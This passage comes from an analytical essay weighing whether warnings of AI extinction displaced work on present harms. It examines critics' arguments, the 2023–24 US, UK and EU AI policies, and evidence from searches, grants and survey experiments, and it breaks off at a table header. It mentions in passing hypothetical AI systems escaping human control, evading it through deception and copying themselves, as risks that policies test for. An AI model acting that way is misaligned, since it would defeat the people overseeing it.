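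Richards and colleagues gave two examples of how measures against extinction could set back work on present harms. Limits on releasing AI models openly might help prevent a networked AI from escaping control, but could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. Requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires about extinction might take time from checking whether their models reinforce social biases. But other measures would help with both problems. An article in TIME proposed independent audits of AI labs, on the grounds that audits had already revealed bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that subvert human control. Richards and colleagues also mentioned keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, a rule that everyone could probably accept. So whether action against extinction sets back work on present harms depends on which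 measures a government picks.

### Conflicts of interest

Other critics have been more concerned with who gives the warnings. In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) define a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest, such as profit, tends to bias someone's judgment about a primary one. AI companies make money from AI, so anyone who relies on them for ethical guidance about it is relying on people with such a conflict.

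The bias needn't be conscious or financial. Nancy Jecker, the paper's lead author, said in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the industry don't need to worry that they will miss out on a job or a loan because of a sexist or ableist algorithm. This would explain how an executive could sincerely put extinction first, since it is one of the few AI dangers that threaten executives as much as anyone else.

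A conflict of interest is a good reason not to let executives lead the debate, but it doesn't show whether they exaggerate the danger or understate it. People on both sides of the academic argument also have institutional ties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google, and Uuk's employer campaigns on existential risk.

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a short article about their paper, Jecker and colleagues argued that talk of human annihilation diverts attention by making misinformation, lost privacy and biased algorithms seem trivial in comparison. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against this, at least for the public. The contrast might still matter to a minister who has time for only one briefing and must rank dangers rather than rate each separately.

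Jecker and colleagues also argued that it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, which they assumed are at least as likely to threaten humanity. But a government could resolve the inconsistency by doing more about those other threats, without doing less about AI. And despite their paper's title, they wanted officials to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, alongside other dangers, present harms and the benefits AI could bring to medicine.

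### How likely a disaster has to be

If the warnings do draw some attention away from present harms, whether this is a mistake depends on how much attention extinction deserves. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, who had already criticized *Nature*'s editorial together with Connelly, proposed a rule in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thought *Nature*'s editors had overlooked this rule.

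Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that it was too cold to launch safely, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation, Price reckoned, has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He suggested that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill eight billion people.

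On this view, the two sides carry unequal burdens of proof, as the prosecution and the defense do in a criminal trial. People who want officials to study extinction need only show that it isn't extremely unlikely, while those who want to set it aside need to be almost certain that it won't happen. Price said that *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to be that certain.

An obvious objection is that the rule would let anyone stop a project by imagining a large enough catastrophe. If we simply multiply deaths by probability, a 1-in-100 chance of losing seven astronauts is as bad as a chance of about 1 in 114 billion of losing eight billion people. At those odds, nearly any new technology might count as a threat to the species. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim a reward so large that even a tiny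 chance of getting it seems worth handing over a wallet. Price called the objection reasonable, and said that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. But he didn't think the objection applied to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

Richards and colleagues had also compared the extinction warnings to Pascal's wager in 2023. Pascal argued that the threat of hell makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. They pointed out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. They thought extinction by a rogue superintelligence was also extremely unlikely, because such a machine would depend on people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power plants. Each step toward automating this work, they argued,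 would give people another chance to intervene. They and Price therefore disagree more about whether the probability of extinction is tiny than about how to treat tiny probabilities.

Loi and colleagues object to putting numbers on existential risk from AI. We can estimate the odds of a coin toss by tossing the coin many times, but estimates of the odds of human-level AI by 2030 rely on expert opinion. They are especially critical of longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations gives a number that no present harm can match, including the violation of people's rights. They accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but argue that this kind of reasoning prevents this.

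Price answered the first complaint by pointing out that nobody had run large statistical trials on the shuttle's seals in the cold either, and that when a decision can't wait, rough expert judgments are all there is to go on. The second complaint weakens the longtermists' case more than Price's, which works with the eight billion people alive today.

But Price's rule doesn't refute the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Officials can use it to decide when to take a risk seriously, but not how many hours to give it or what to drop in exchange. Price acknowledged that limited time and money force choices, and recommended governing short-term and long-term risks together, partly to avoid inefficient specialization.

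Swoboda and colleagues relied on a forum post whose author eventually concluded that the dispute about distraction was unimportant. On this view, people who agreed on how likely and how severe each danger was would have little left to argue about, and people who disagree on that will probably go on calling each other's concerns distractions. This seems largely right, since people rarely call a warning a distraction when they accept that the danger is real and serious. But agreement about the risks would not settle whether work on one takes resources from work on another. Two officials who both put the chance of extinction at 5% would still want to know whether a new office for frontier models would take its staff from the agency that investigates biased hiring.

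### The tobacco comparison

Companies that sell dangerous products usually play down the danger, and critics and defenders have drawn opposite lessons from this history. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to scientific findings about smoking by asking for more evidence. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, added that even the nuclear industry had always minimized the risk of catastrophe. AI executives advertise that risk, which he concluded is a new strategy. He argued that directing attention to future dangers makes current ones seem smaller and lets the executives present themselves as the only people able to control what they have built.

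Swoboda and colleagues read the history of the tobacco and energy industries as showing that executives dominated policy discussions while minimizing risks, so executives evidently don't need to talk of catastrophe to be heard. They also think frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. Both points make deliberate diversion look like a poor explanation for the warnings about AI.

Both sides agree that it is unusual for a company to warn about its own product, but the history doesn't show whether AI companies do so out of sincere fear or as a strategy, because either would produce the same public statements. In 2014, as Jecker and colleagues recount, Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, and he had no AI company to protect.

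The contrast with tobacco is also less sharp than Kayser-Bril suggests. He reports that in a recent court case about addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak. Similarly, OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system. So technology companies still play down the harm their current products do, even as some warn about the future. Those that do both may be trying to divert attention, or their executives may fear superintelligence and prefer not to pay for present harms.

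Kayser-Bril's evidence of intent is circumstantial. He notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 then paused, but the letter had asked all labs to stop together, and a company might sincerely want that without being willing to stop alone. He also points to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction warning in a speech in September 2023, praised voluntary rules for AI companies seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, also say the speech echoed the Center for AI Safety's statement, so the warning did reach a very senior official. But companies were lobbying to narrow the Act even before the warnings, and that lobbying could explain her later position just as well.

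Better evidence could come from several places:

- **Internal documents.** Kayser-Bril can name the hotel where the cigarette executives met. For AI he offers only a "perhaps" about a secret meeting in spring 2023, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and pushed ahead. A memo advising staff to bring up extinction whenever a legislator asks about discrimination would be strong evidence of diversion.
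- **Records of private meetings.** If companies are diverting attention, they should raise extinction in meetings about liability, copyright or hiring software. If they are sincere, it should come up mostly in meetings about frontier models.
- **Timing.** Diversion predicts that warnings will cluster before votes on present-harm provisions. Sincere alarm predicts that they will follow surprising advances in what AI can do.

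The best evidence of whether companies are sincere about extinction would be how they respond when their warnings lead to costly regulation. Loi and colleagues went further than Calo, arguing that the risk of extinction costs a company nothing in the near term, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. Binding and costly duties for frontier models would change this. Once a legislature proposed them, a company that had talked about extinction only to avoid regulation would have good reason to stop. A company that opposed the duties might still be sincere, since it could think the bill badly drafted, but one that supported them at real cost to itself would be hard to accuse of diversion.

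## What governments adopted from mid-2023 to mid-2024

Between July 2023 and June 2024, the United States, Britain and the European Union produced four major AI policies: a set of company promises, an executive order, an international declaration and a law. All four address both present harms and severe risks from frontier models, so fear of extinction did not keep governments from considering other concerns. The policies differ much more in whom they required to act than in which risks they cover.

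### Promises at the White House

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce voluntary commitments on the risks of AI. According to a White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, protect the weights of unreleased models, and develop watermarks or similar ways for people to tell when AI had made a picture or recording. They also promised to report publicly on their systems' effects on fairness and bias, and to give priority to research on discrimination and privacy.

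The testing was meant to cover both kinds of danger. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists misuse, "societal risks" and national security among the areas to test. NTD's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, and Other Tech Firms Agree to AI Safeguards* reported that the same tests would look for discrimination and for systems that might copy themselves. People who expect work on one danger to help with the other could cite this as an example, since a company that sets up a testing team for one can use it for both.

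But the companies promised less about bias than about security. An outsider could in principle check whether a company had tested a model for biological and cyber dangers before releasing it. On discrimination, the companies mainly promised to do research and to release AI that "mitigates" it. Those promises do little for someone who has just lost a job offer because of biased software.

Neither set of promises was binding. The companies said they would start immediately, but they faced no penalty for stopping, and no official had the job of checking whether they complied. The Federal Trade Commission can punish companies for deceiving the public, so it might have acted on a flagrantly broken promise. When eight more companies signed up in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)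 described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

The July fact sheet also gives some evidence of whom officials were consulting. Biden and Vice President Harris met four chief executives in May, and the White House then held a meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. In July Harris discussed AI with consumer, labor and civil rights leaders, who were allies of the critics. The companies got more meetings than the critics' allies did, but the one they requested was about cybersecurity rather than extinction.

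### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed an executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Cameron Kerry wrote in Brookings' *Will the White House AI executive order deliver on its promises* that it might be the longest and most detailed executive order in history. The order's opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers and stifled competition before national security, and doesn't mention extinction.

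The order's frontier-safety measures apply mainly to "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Biden's drafters avoided the term "frontier models" in this definition. Some critics thought the term was a branding exercise, according to The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023).

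The White House gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing such models or intending to. The companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. Until the department set its own threshold, the model reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. No general model was publicly known to have passed the 10²⁶ threshold yet.

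Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets presidents demand information from industry. Anyone who willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine was too small to deter Google, though the prison term might have done so. But companies only had to report, so they could still release a model that failed every test as long as they told the government.

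**Duties on agencies.** The sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy are long, and nearly all their instructions are to federal officials. The Labor Department had 180 days to publish voluntary best practices for employers using AI. The Justice Department had a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. The Agriculture Department had to issue guidance to states that use algorithms to run its benefit programs, covering when applicants can appeal to a human. The budget office had to review the personal data that agencies buy from brokers, and other agencies had to support research on technologies that protect privacy.

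In his executive order, Biden only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to use their powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. The order's definition of "agency" excludes these regulators because Congress set them up to be partly independent of the president. They have some of the strongest powers over present harms, so their exclusion seriously limited what the order could do.

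The order's only new duties for AI developers concerned frontier models, while people harmed by AI got reports and guidance. This is probably because presidents can't impose duties on private companies without a law that authorizes them. The Defense Production Act let Biden collect information related to national defense, but he had no equivalent law for making companies test hiring software for bias. He probably would have done the same about such software if nobody had warned of extinction.

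The guidance also mattered more than it might seem to, because some of it concerned laws that already carried penalties. The order told the Department of Housing and Urban Development to explain how tenant-screening software might violate the Fair Housing Act. It also told the Labor Department to clarify that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for every hour they work. The housing guidance added no new rule for landlords, but tenants can still sue them under the Fair Housing Act.

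### The budget office's memo

The strictest provision on present harms came five months later, in March 2024. Biden had told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB's memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

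An agency that wanted software to help decide who receives benefits, for example, would have to:

- write down what the software was for, what could go wrong, and whether the data suited the purpose;
- test it in realistic conditions and have somebody who had not built it review the results;
- check whether it worked significantly worse for some demographic groups, and reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias;
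- consult the communities it affected;
- stop using it for decisions if the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

An agency that got a bad result had to fix the system or stop using it. This requirement was much stricter than the reporting duty for frontier models, which allowed a developer to report a bad result and carry on.

The memo also had large gaps. OMB exempted the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. OMB could also grant extensions of up to a year, and each agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary as far as the law allowed. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained that exceptions for "sensitive law enforcement" information might undermine the memo, given the harm facial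 recognition and predictive policing had already done. It also objected that the memo did not cover state agencies, even those that receive federal money.

NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the reporting duty for frontier developers. But the replacement memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, kept a version of the rule for agencies, which must still apply minimum practices to "high-impact AI" and plan to stop using systems that perform badly.

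### How the critics judged the order

Joy Buolamwini had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms shifts legislative attention. In Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI* (2023), she called the order "quite comprehensive" and said it gave Congress a roadmap. She wanted more protection for artists and writers whose work companies had used without consent, and for biometric data, so that nobody would need a face scan to use a government service. She also warned officials against "corporate capture", in which the companies end up writing the rules.

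Sarah Myers West runs the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. In the institute's *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*, she praised the White House for taking up labor, civil rights, privacy and competition, and said nobody could address AI's future risks without adequately addressing the present. She too wanted strong enforcement.

Most of the complaints were about how little the order could make anyone do:

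- Scientific American reported that, apart from its mandates on safety testing, the order mostly created task forces, reports and guidelines.
- Fight for the Future (2023), a digital rights group, welcomed the attention to existing harms but doubted that the order would make anyone safer, especially from police use of AI.
- In Northeastern University's *Six leading AI experts weigh in on the White House executive order*, one expert wished the directive had "more teeth", and the summary faulted the equity section for leaving out employment and education. This is partly wrong, since that section did order guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, and another section covered nondiscriminatory AI in schools.
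- A contributor to New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* thought the order was long on civil rights but short on equity, a term it never defined.

Margaret Mitchell came closest to claiming that security testing had displaced work on present harms. In Newsio's *Biden's AI order didn't go far enough to address fairness* (2023), she objected that the order relied on red-teaming, in which testers attack a finished model to find its faults, instead of "more critical approaches to evaluation". She compared red-teaming to whack-a-mole. One method she preferred was disaggregated evaluation, which measures how well a model works for different groups of people instead of on average. If she is right, security testing crowded out a method better suited to detecting discrimination. OMB's memo did require agencies to compare performance across demographic groups,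 but nobody required this of the companies building the models.

The push for the order's civil rights provisions began before the extinction warnings. The White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, and in February 2023 Biden had told agencies to root out bias in the AI they used. *Advocates Call for White House Action on AI Harms* (Miller, 2023) reports that civil society groups used two hacking conferences in August 2023 to press the administration about the coming order. In October, members of Congress wrote asking Biden to include the Blueprint's protections, and *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden's AI Executive Order* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2023) applauded him for doing so. These groups and lawmakers would have pressed for the protections without the warnings. The warnings may have made the order longer or brought it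 forward, which could have helped them, but these documents don't establish whether that happened.

### Bletchley Park

The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In a speech the week before, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so such warnings almost certainly helped to set the summit's agenda.

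On the first day, four roundtables discussed the risks of frontier AI. One was about misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, another about unpredictable leaps in capability, and a third about loss of human control. The fourth covered the risks of frontier AI spreading through society, including bias, crime, global inequality and threats to elections. By this count, three of the four discussions were about severe future risks, and all of AI's present harms shared the fourth.

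The organizers had written beforehand that their focus on misuse and loss of control was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", which included misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. They thought existing international processes and each country's own laws were the best way to address those.

More than 100 organizations and individuals protested in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, two days before the summit began. Its organizers included the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while giving a few large companies a privileged place. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, such as workers fired by an algorithm and loan applicants rejected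 because of where they live. They thought the summit focused too much on remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules.

Swoboda and colleagues defended the summit's scope on grounds similar to the organizers', arguing that an international meeting should be expected to discuss global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of particular habitats. This is a good reason to discuss an engineered pandemic, which would not stop at a border, but a weaker reason to leave out many present harms, which are also international. Companies sell the same models in dozens of countries and hire workers in poorer ones to label their data. An international agreement on data labelers' pay could be at least as useful to a union in Nairobi as an agreement on loss of control could be to a British minister.

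The organizers also left present harms to national governments, and this half of their argument is stronger for some countries than for others. The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union, was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, which it adopted in May 2024. The European Union was finishing its AI Act. But Britain had no AI law, and in a March 2023 policy paper its government had asked existing regulators to apply general principles without giving them new powers. Ministers were also promoting a data bill that would have loosened the limits on fully automated decisions. So the organizers' own government was doing little about present harms. The extinction warnings can't explain this, because the government had introduced the first version of the data bill in July 2022.

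The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also agreed that fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection were "critically important" and needed to be addressed. But the program they agreed on was about frontier safety. They would identify shared risks, build scientific understanding of them, and develop policies such as safety tests. None of this was legally binding. The British government started an AI Safety Institute with a permanent staff to test advanced models, but the summit created nothing comparable to address biased hiring or the treatment of data labelers.

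On the day the summit opened, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London arguing for a wider meaning of "existential". She accepted that AI might endanger humanity through cyberattacks or biological weapons, but said that other harms already "feel existential" to the people who suffer them. Her examples were an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Meredith Whittaker had made the same argument in May, when she criticized Hinton. Six months later, a summit about catastrophe gave Harris an occasion to repeat it to the world's press.

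Harris's wider use of the word "existential" may help people harmed by AI to get attention, but it makes an already vague term less precise. She also announced an American AI Safety Institute. The following month Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had led Twitter's work on AI ethics, told a congressional committee that the new institute must cover bias and discrimination as well as future risks. According to Chowdhury (2023), there was already significant evidence of AI infringing on civil rights.

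The Bletchley summit would probably not have happened without the warnings about existential risk, so its three roundtables on catastrophe did not displace any that Sunak had planned on discrimination. But officials from 28 countries spent weeks preparing for it, and some of them also worked on data protection or employment. Any time they lost from that work would be displacement, but nobody has measured it. The protesters have a stronger case about access, because a government that had decided to hold a large summit on AI could have invited more unions and given them more of the agenda.

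### The EU AI Act before and after the warnings

The EU AI Act allows something closer to a controlled comparison, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the warnings, and the final law dates from June 2024. Kayser-Bril notes that Commission documents from 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and required makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow human oversight. It contained no duties for general-purpose models as such.

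Two institutions then had to agree on changes: the European Parliament, and the Council, which represents the member states.

| Change from the 2021 draft to the 2024 law | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose AI models, with extra ones for systemic risk | Parliament and, in an earlier form, the Council; France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in late 2023 |
| New bans, such as on emotion recognition at work and in schools, and on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet | Parliament and digital rights groups |
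| Assessments of the effect on fundamental rights before some high-risk systems go into use | Parliament and digital rights groups |
| A right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems | Parliament |
| A way for systems in listed areas to escape high-risk status | The Council and industry; Parliament accepted a narrower version |
| An exemption for national security | The Council |

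Every maker of a general-purpose model must now document it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. That threshold is one-tenth of Biden's. Its maker must also test the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties go further than Biden's because they require the company to reduce the risks it finds.

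The extinction warnings visibly influenced the EU's AI Act. Its preamble lists among the risks to consider "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, and models that copy themselves. But the same passage includes discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, and the law's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights. A regulator could therefore use a rule partly inspired by fear of rogue AI against a model that spreads discrimination on a large scale.

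The Council had proposed applying some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems in December 2022, before the warnings and a week after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT's success would probably have led to stronger rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The special tier for systemic risk appeared only in the autumn of 2023, so the warnings most plausibly influenced that part.

**Fundamental rights.** Protections for rights also grew during the negotiations. Besides the new bans, the law requires public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that score people's credit, to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's rights before using it. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. More than 100 civil society groups had asked for rights assessments and wider bans in November 2021, and Parliament took up many of their demands. Parliament had wanted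 nearly everyone using a high-risk system to do the assessment, but the groups had to settle for the narrower rule.

The biggest loss was in the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk. Under the 2021 draft, software for a listed use, such as sorting job applications, was automatically high-risk. The final law lets its maker decide that it isn't if it only does something limited, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human decision. A system that profiles people always stays high-risk, and the maker of any exempted system must register it and keep a written justification. Parliament had wanted makers to notify a regulator, which could object, but the final law doesn't require anyone to approve the maker's judgment in advance.

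Member states also won an exemption for national security and kept exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in public for certain serious cases. The police exceptions made the law weaker than the complete ban Parliament had voted for in June 2023, but the 2021 draft had similar exceptions.

Most of these weaknesses had supporters before the pause letter. The Council's December 2022 text contained the national security exemption and a way to avoid high-risk status. OpenAI lobbied that same year against high-risk status for its own models. This order of events counts against the claim that the extinction warnings caused the loopholes.

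The better argument for displacement is that negotiators may have traded one set of protections for another. In December 2023 they held final talks lasting about 36 hours over three days. They dealt with general-purpose models in a long first session and left several disputes over biometrics and policing for the next one. Parliament was defending binding rules for general-purpose models against three of the largest member states, and may have made concessions on police surveillance to keep those rules. If so, some people are less protected from facial recognition because legislators cared about frontier models. Only the negotiators could confirm whether they made such a trade.

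The EU AI Act's highest fines are for present harms rather than frontier risks. Companies that use a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the duties on high-risk systems or general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%. The bans also took effect first, in February 2025, followed by the duties for general-purpose models that August. Companies got the longest time to prepare for the main duties on high-risk systems, which also address present harms. These were due in August 2026, until the EU postponed them that year.

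| Measure | Present harms | Frontier models | What it shows about displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Promises on watermarks, reporting and research into bias | Promises to test models and protect their weights | Not complete; promises on bias were vaguer, but neither kind was binding |
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 memo | Binding rules for agencies' own AI; mostly guidance for everyone else | Companies had to report on the largest models until January 2025 | Not complete; the president's limited powers explain most of the imbalance |
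| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | One of four roundtables on risk; supportive words in the declaration | Three of four roundtables; a new testing institute in Britain | The strongest evidence of unequal attention, though the summit itself probably owed its existence to the warnings |
| EU AI Act, 2021 draft to 2024 law | New bans and rights assessments, but a way out of high-risk status | New binding duties for general-purpose models | Not complete; both kinds of protection grew, and the main loopholes had supporters before the warnings. A trade in the final talks is possible |

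## Public attention, news coverage and funding, measured from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 both sides made confident claims about where attention was going, but hardly anyone checked them. The forum post that Swoboda and colleagues later relied on, written late that year, seems to have been the first attempt to do so with numbers. Its author disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. Besides the new policies, he examined Google searches, Twitter followers and foundation grants, and concluded that they gave some reason to think the warnings had not yet taken attention or money from present harms. Since then, other researchers have run survey experiments, counted news articles and tested campaign messages.

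### Google searches and Twitter followers

Because ChatGPT had raised interest in nearly every AI topic, he used a causal model instead of a simple before-and-after comparison. In the model, general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in another topic, such as algorithmic bias. Interest in existential risk may then directly affect interest in the other topic. Using search data from January 2022 onward, he held general interest in AI constant to isolate this direct effect.

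He did this for 14 topics, including present harms, prominent critics and organizations that work on AI's effects on society. Five of his results are below, in standard deviations, which measure how much interest in a topic normally varies. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from its median level of interest to about the 62nd percentile.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Actual change after the warnings took off |
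|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

For ten of the 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, the interval contains zero, so the model doesn't show whether the warnings raised or lowered interest. Of the other four, the estimated effect is positive for two and negative for two, copyright and "AI ethics". Searches for both of these grew a great deal over the period, so if the estimates are right, they would have grown even more without the warnings. The author named only copyright as a possible case of distraction, and he pointed out that people search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI.

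The model assumes that, apart from general interest in AI, whatever makes people search for existential risk is unrelated to whatever makes them search for the other topic. This is hard to believe. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article that quotes Hinton on extinction and Bender on exploited workers. Searches for both go up, and the model wrongly attributes the rise in searches for Bender to interest in extinction. A big copyright lawsuit in a week with no news about extinction would push the estimate for copyright the other way. The author acknowledged that the model was inaccurate.

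He also ran a check that gives another reason for doubt. If the model works, it should show that interest in extinction raises interest in the people best known for warning about it. The estimated increases were only 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell, 0.2 for Max Tegmark and 0.1 for Nick Bostrom, and the estimate for the safety researcher Paul Christiano was a fall of 0.1. The estimate for Bender, one of the fiercest critics of the warnings, is larger than any of these. It seems more likely that the model was picking up articles that quoted both sides than that the warnings really raised interest in her most.

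Critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, and Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender each had a sudden jump around that time. This fits with journalists going to Whittaker for comment when Hinton left Google. But people who follow Bender for her arguments about superintelligence may not become more interested in the people who label data.

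### Grants

The forum author also listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics groups, to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and DAIR.

| Recipient | Funder | 2019 to 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $0.21 million (2019); $0.20 million (2020); $0.57 million over five years (2021) | $1.33 million over three years |
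| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | None listed | $0.50 million over two years |
| AI for the People | Ford | $0.30 million (2021) | None listed |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $0.20 million over two years (2021) | $0.35 million over two years |
| DAIR | Ford | $1.00 million over three years (2021) | $1.10 million over two years |
| DAIR | MacArthur | $1.00 million over two years (2021) | None listed |

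He took these figures as a sign that such groups were not finding it harder to raise money. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding for these three groups. Ford made its 2023 grants in August, well after the extinction statement. Its new grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was worth about $440,000 a year, compared with about $115,000 a year for its 2021 grant.

But the two foundations' awards to these groups rose only from about $3.1 million in 2021 to $3.3 million in 2023, an increase that inflation would have cancelled, even though interest in AI had soared. DAIR may even have lost funding, since the list shows nothing to replace MacArthur's two-year grant. It is also unclear when in 2023 MacArthur made its grants, so it might have decided on them before the warnings, and foundations often take months to change their priorities anyway.

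On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced that they intended to give more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. That is about 60 times the 2023 grants in the table, although the philanthropies gave no timeline. The pledge suggests that funders had not lost interest in present harms. But ChatGPT alone could have prompted it, so it doesn't show what effect the extinction warnings had.

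These figures cover only work on present harms, and they end in 2023. Figures for work on existential risk would help, but even a steep rise in its funding would not by itself show displacement. If a funder such as Open Philanthropy would never have supported the Algorithmic Justice League, the money it spends on preventing extinction takes nothing from the League. A test for displacement would examine grants from foundations that could plausibly support either kind of work, to see whether they moved money from one to the other after the spring of 2023.

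### Three experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran experiments that give much better evidence about cause and effect, because participants were assigned to groups at random. They recruited different people for each study through Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

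Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated what AI might do. After Study 1, the researchers noticed that their main question, about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, mixed up several things, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to suit the results. With so many tests, some results will look statistically significant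 by chance, so the researchers also reported P-values adjusted for the number of tests.

The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. The effects are in points on the scale shown.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
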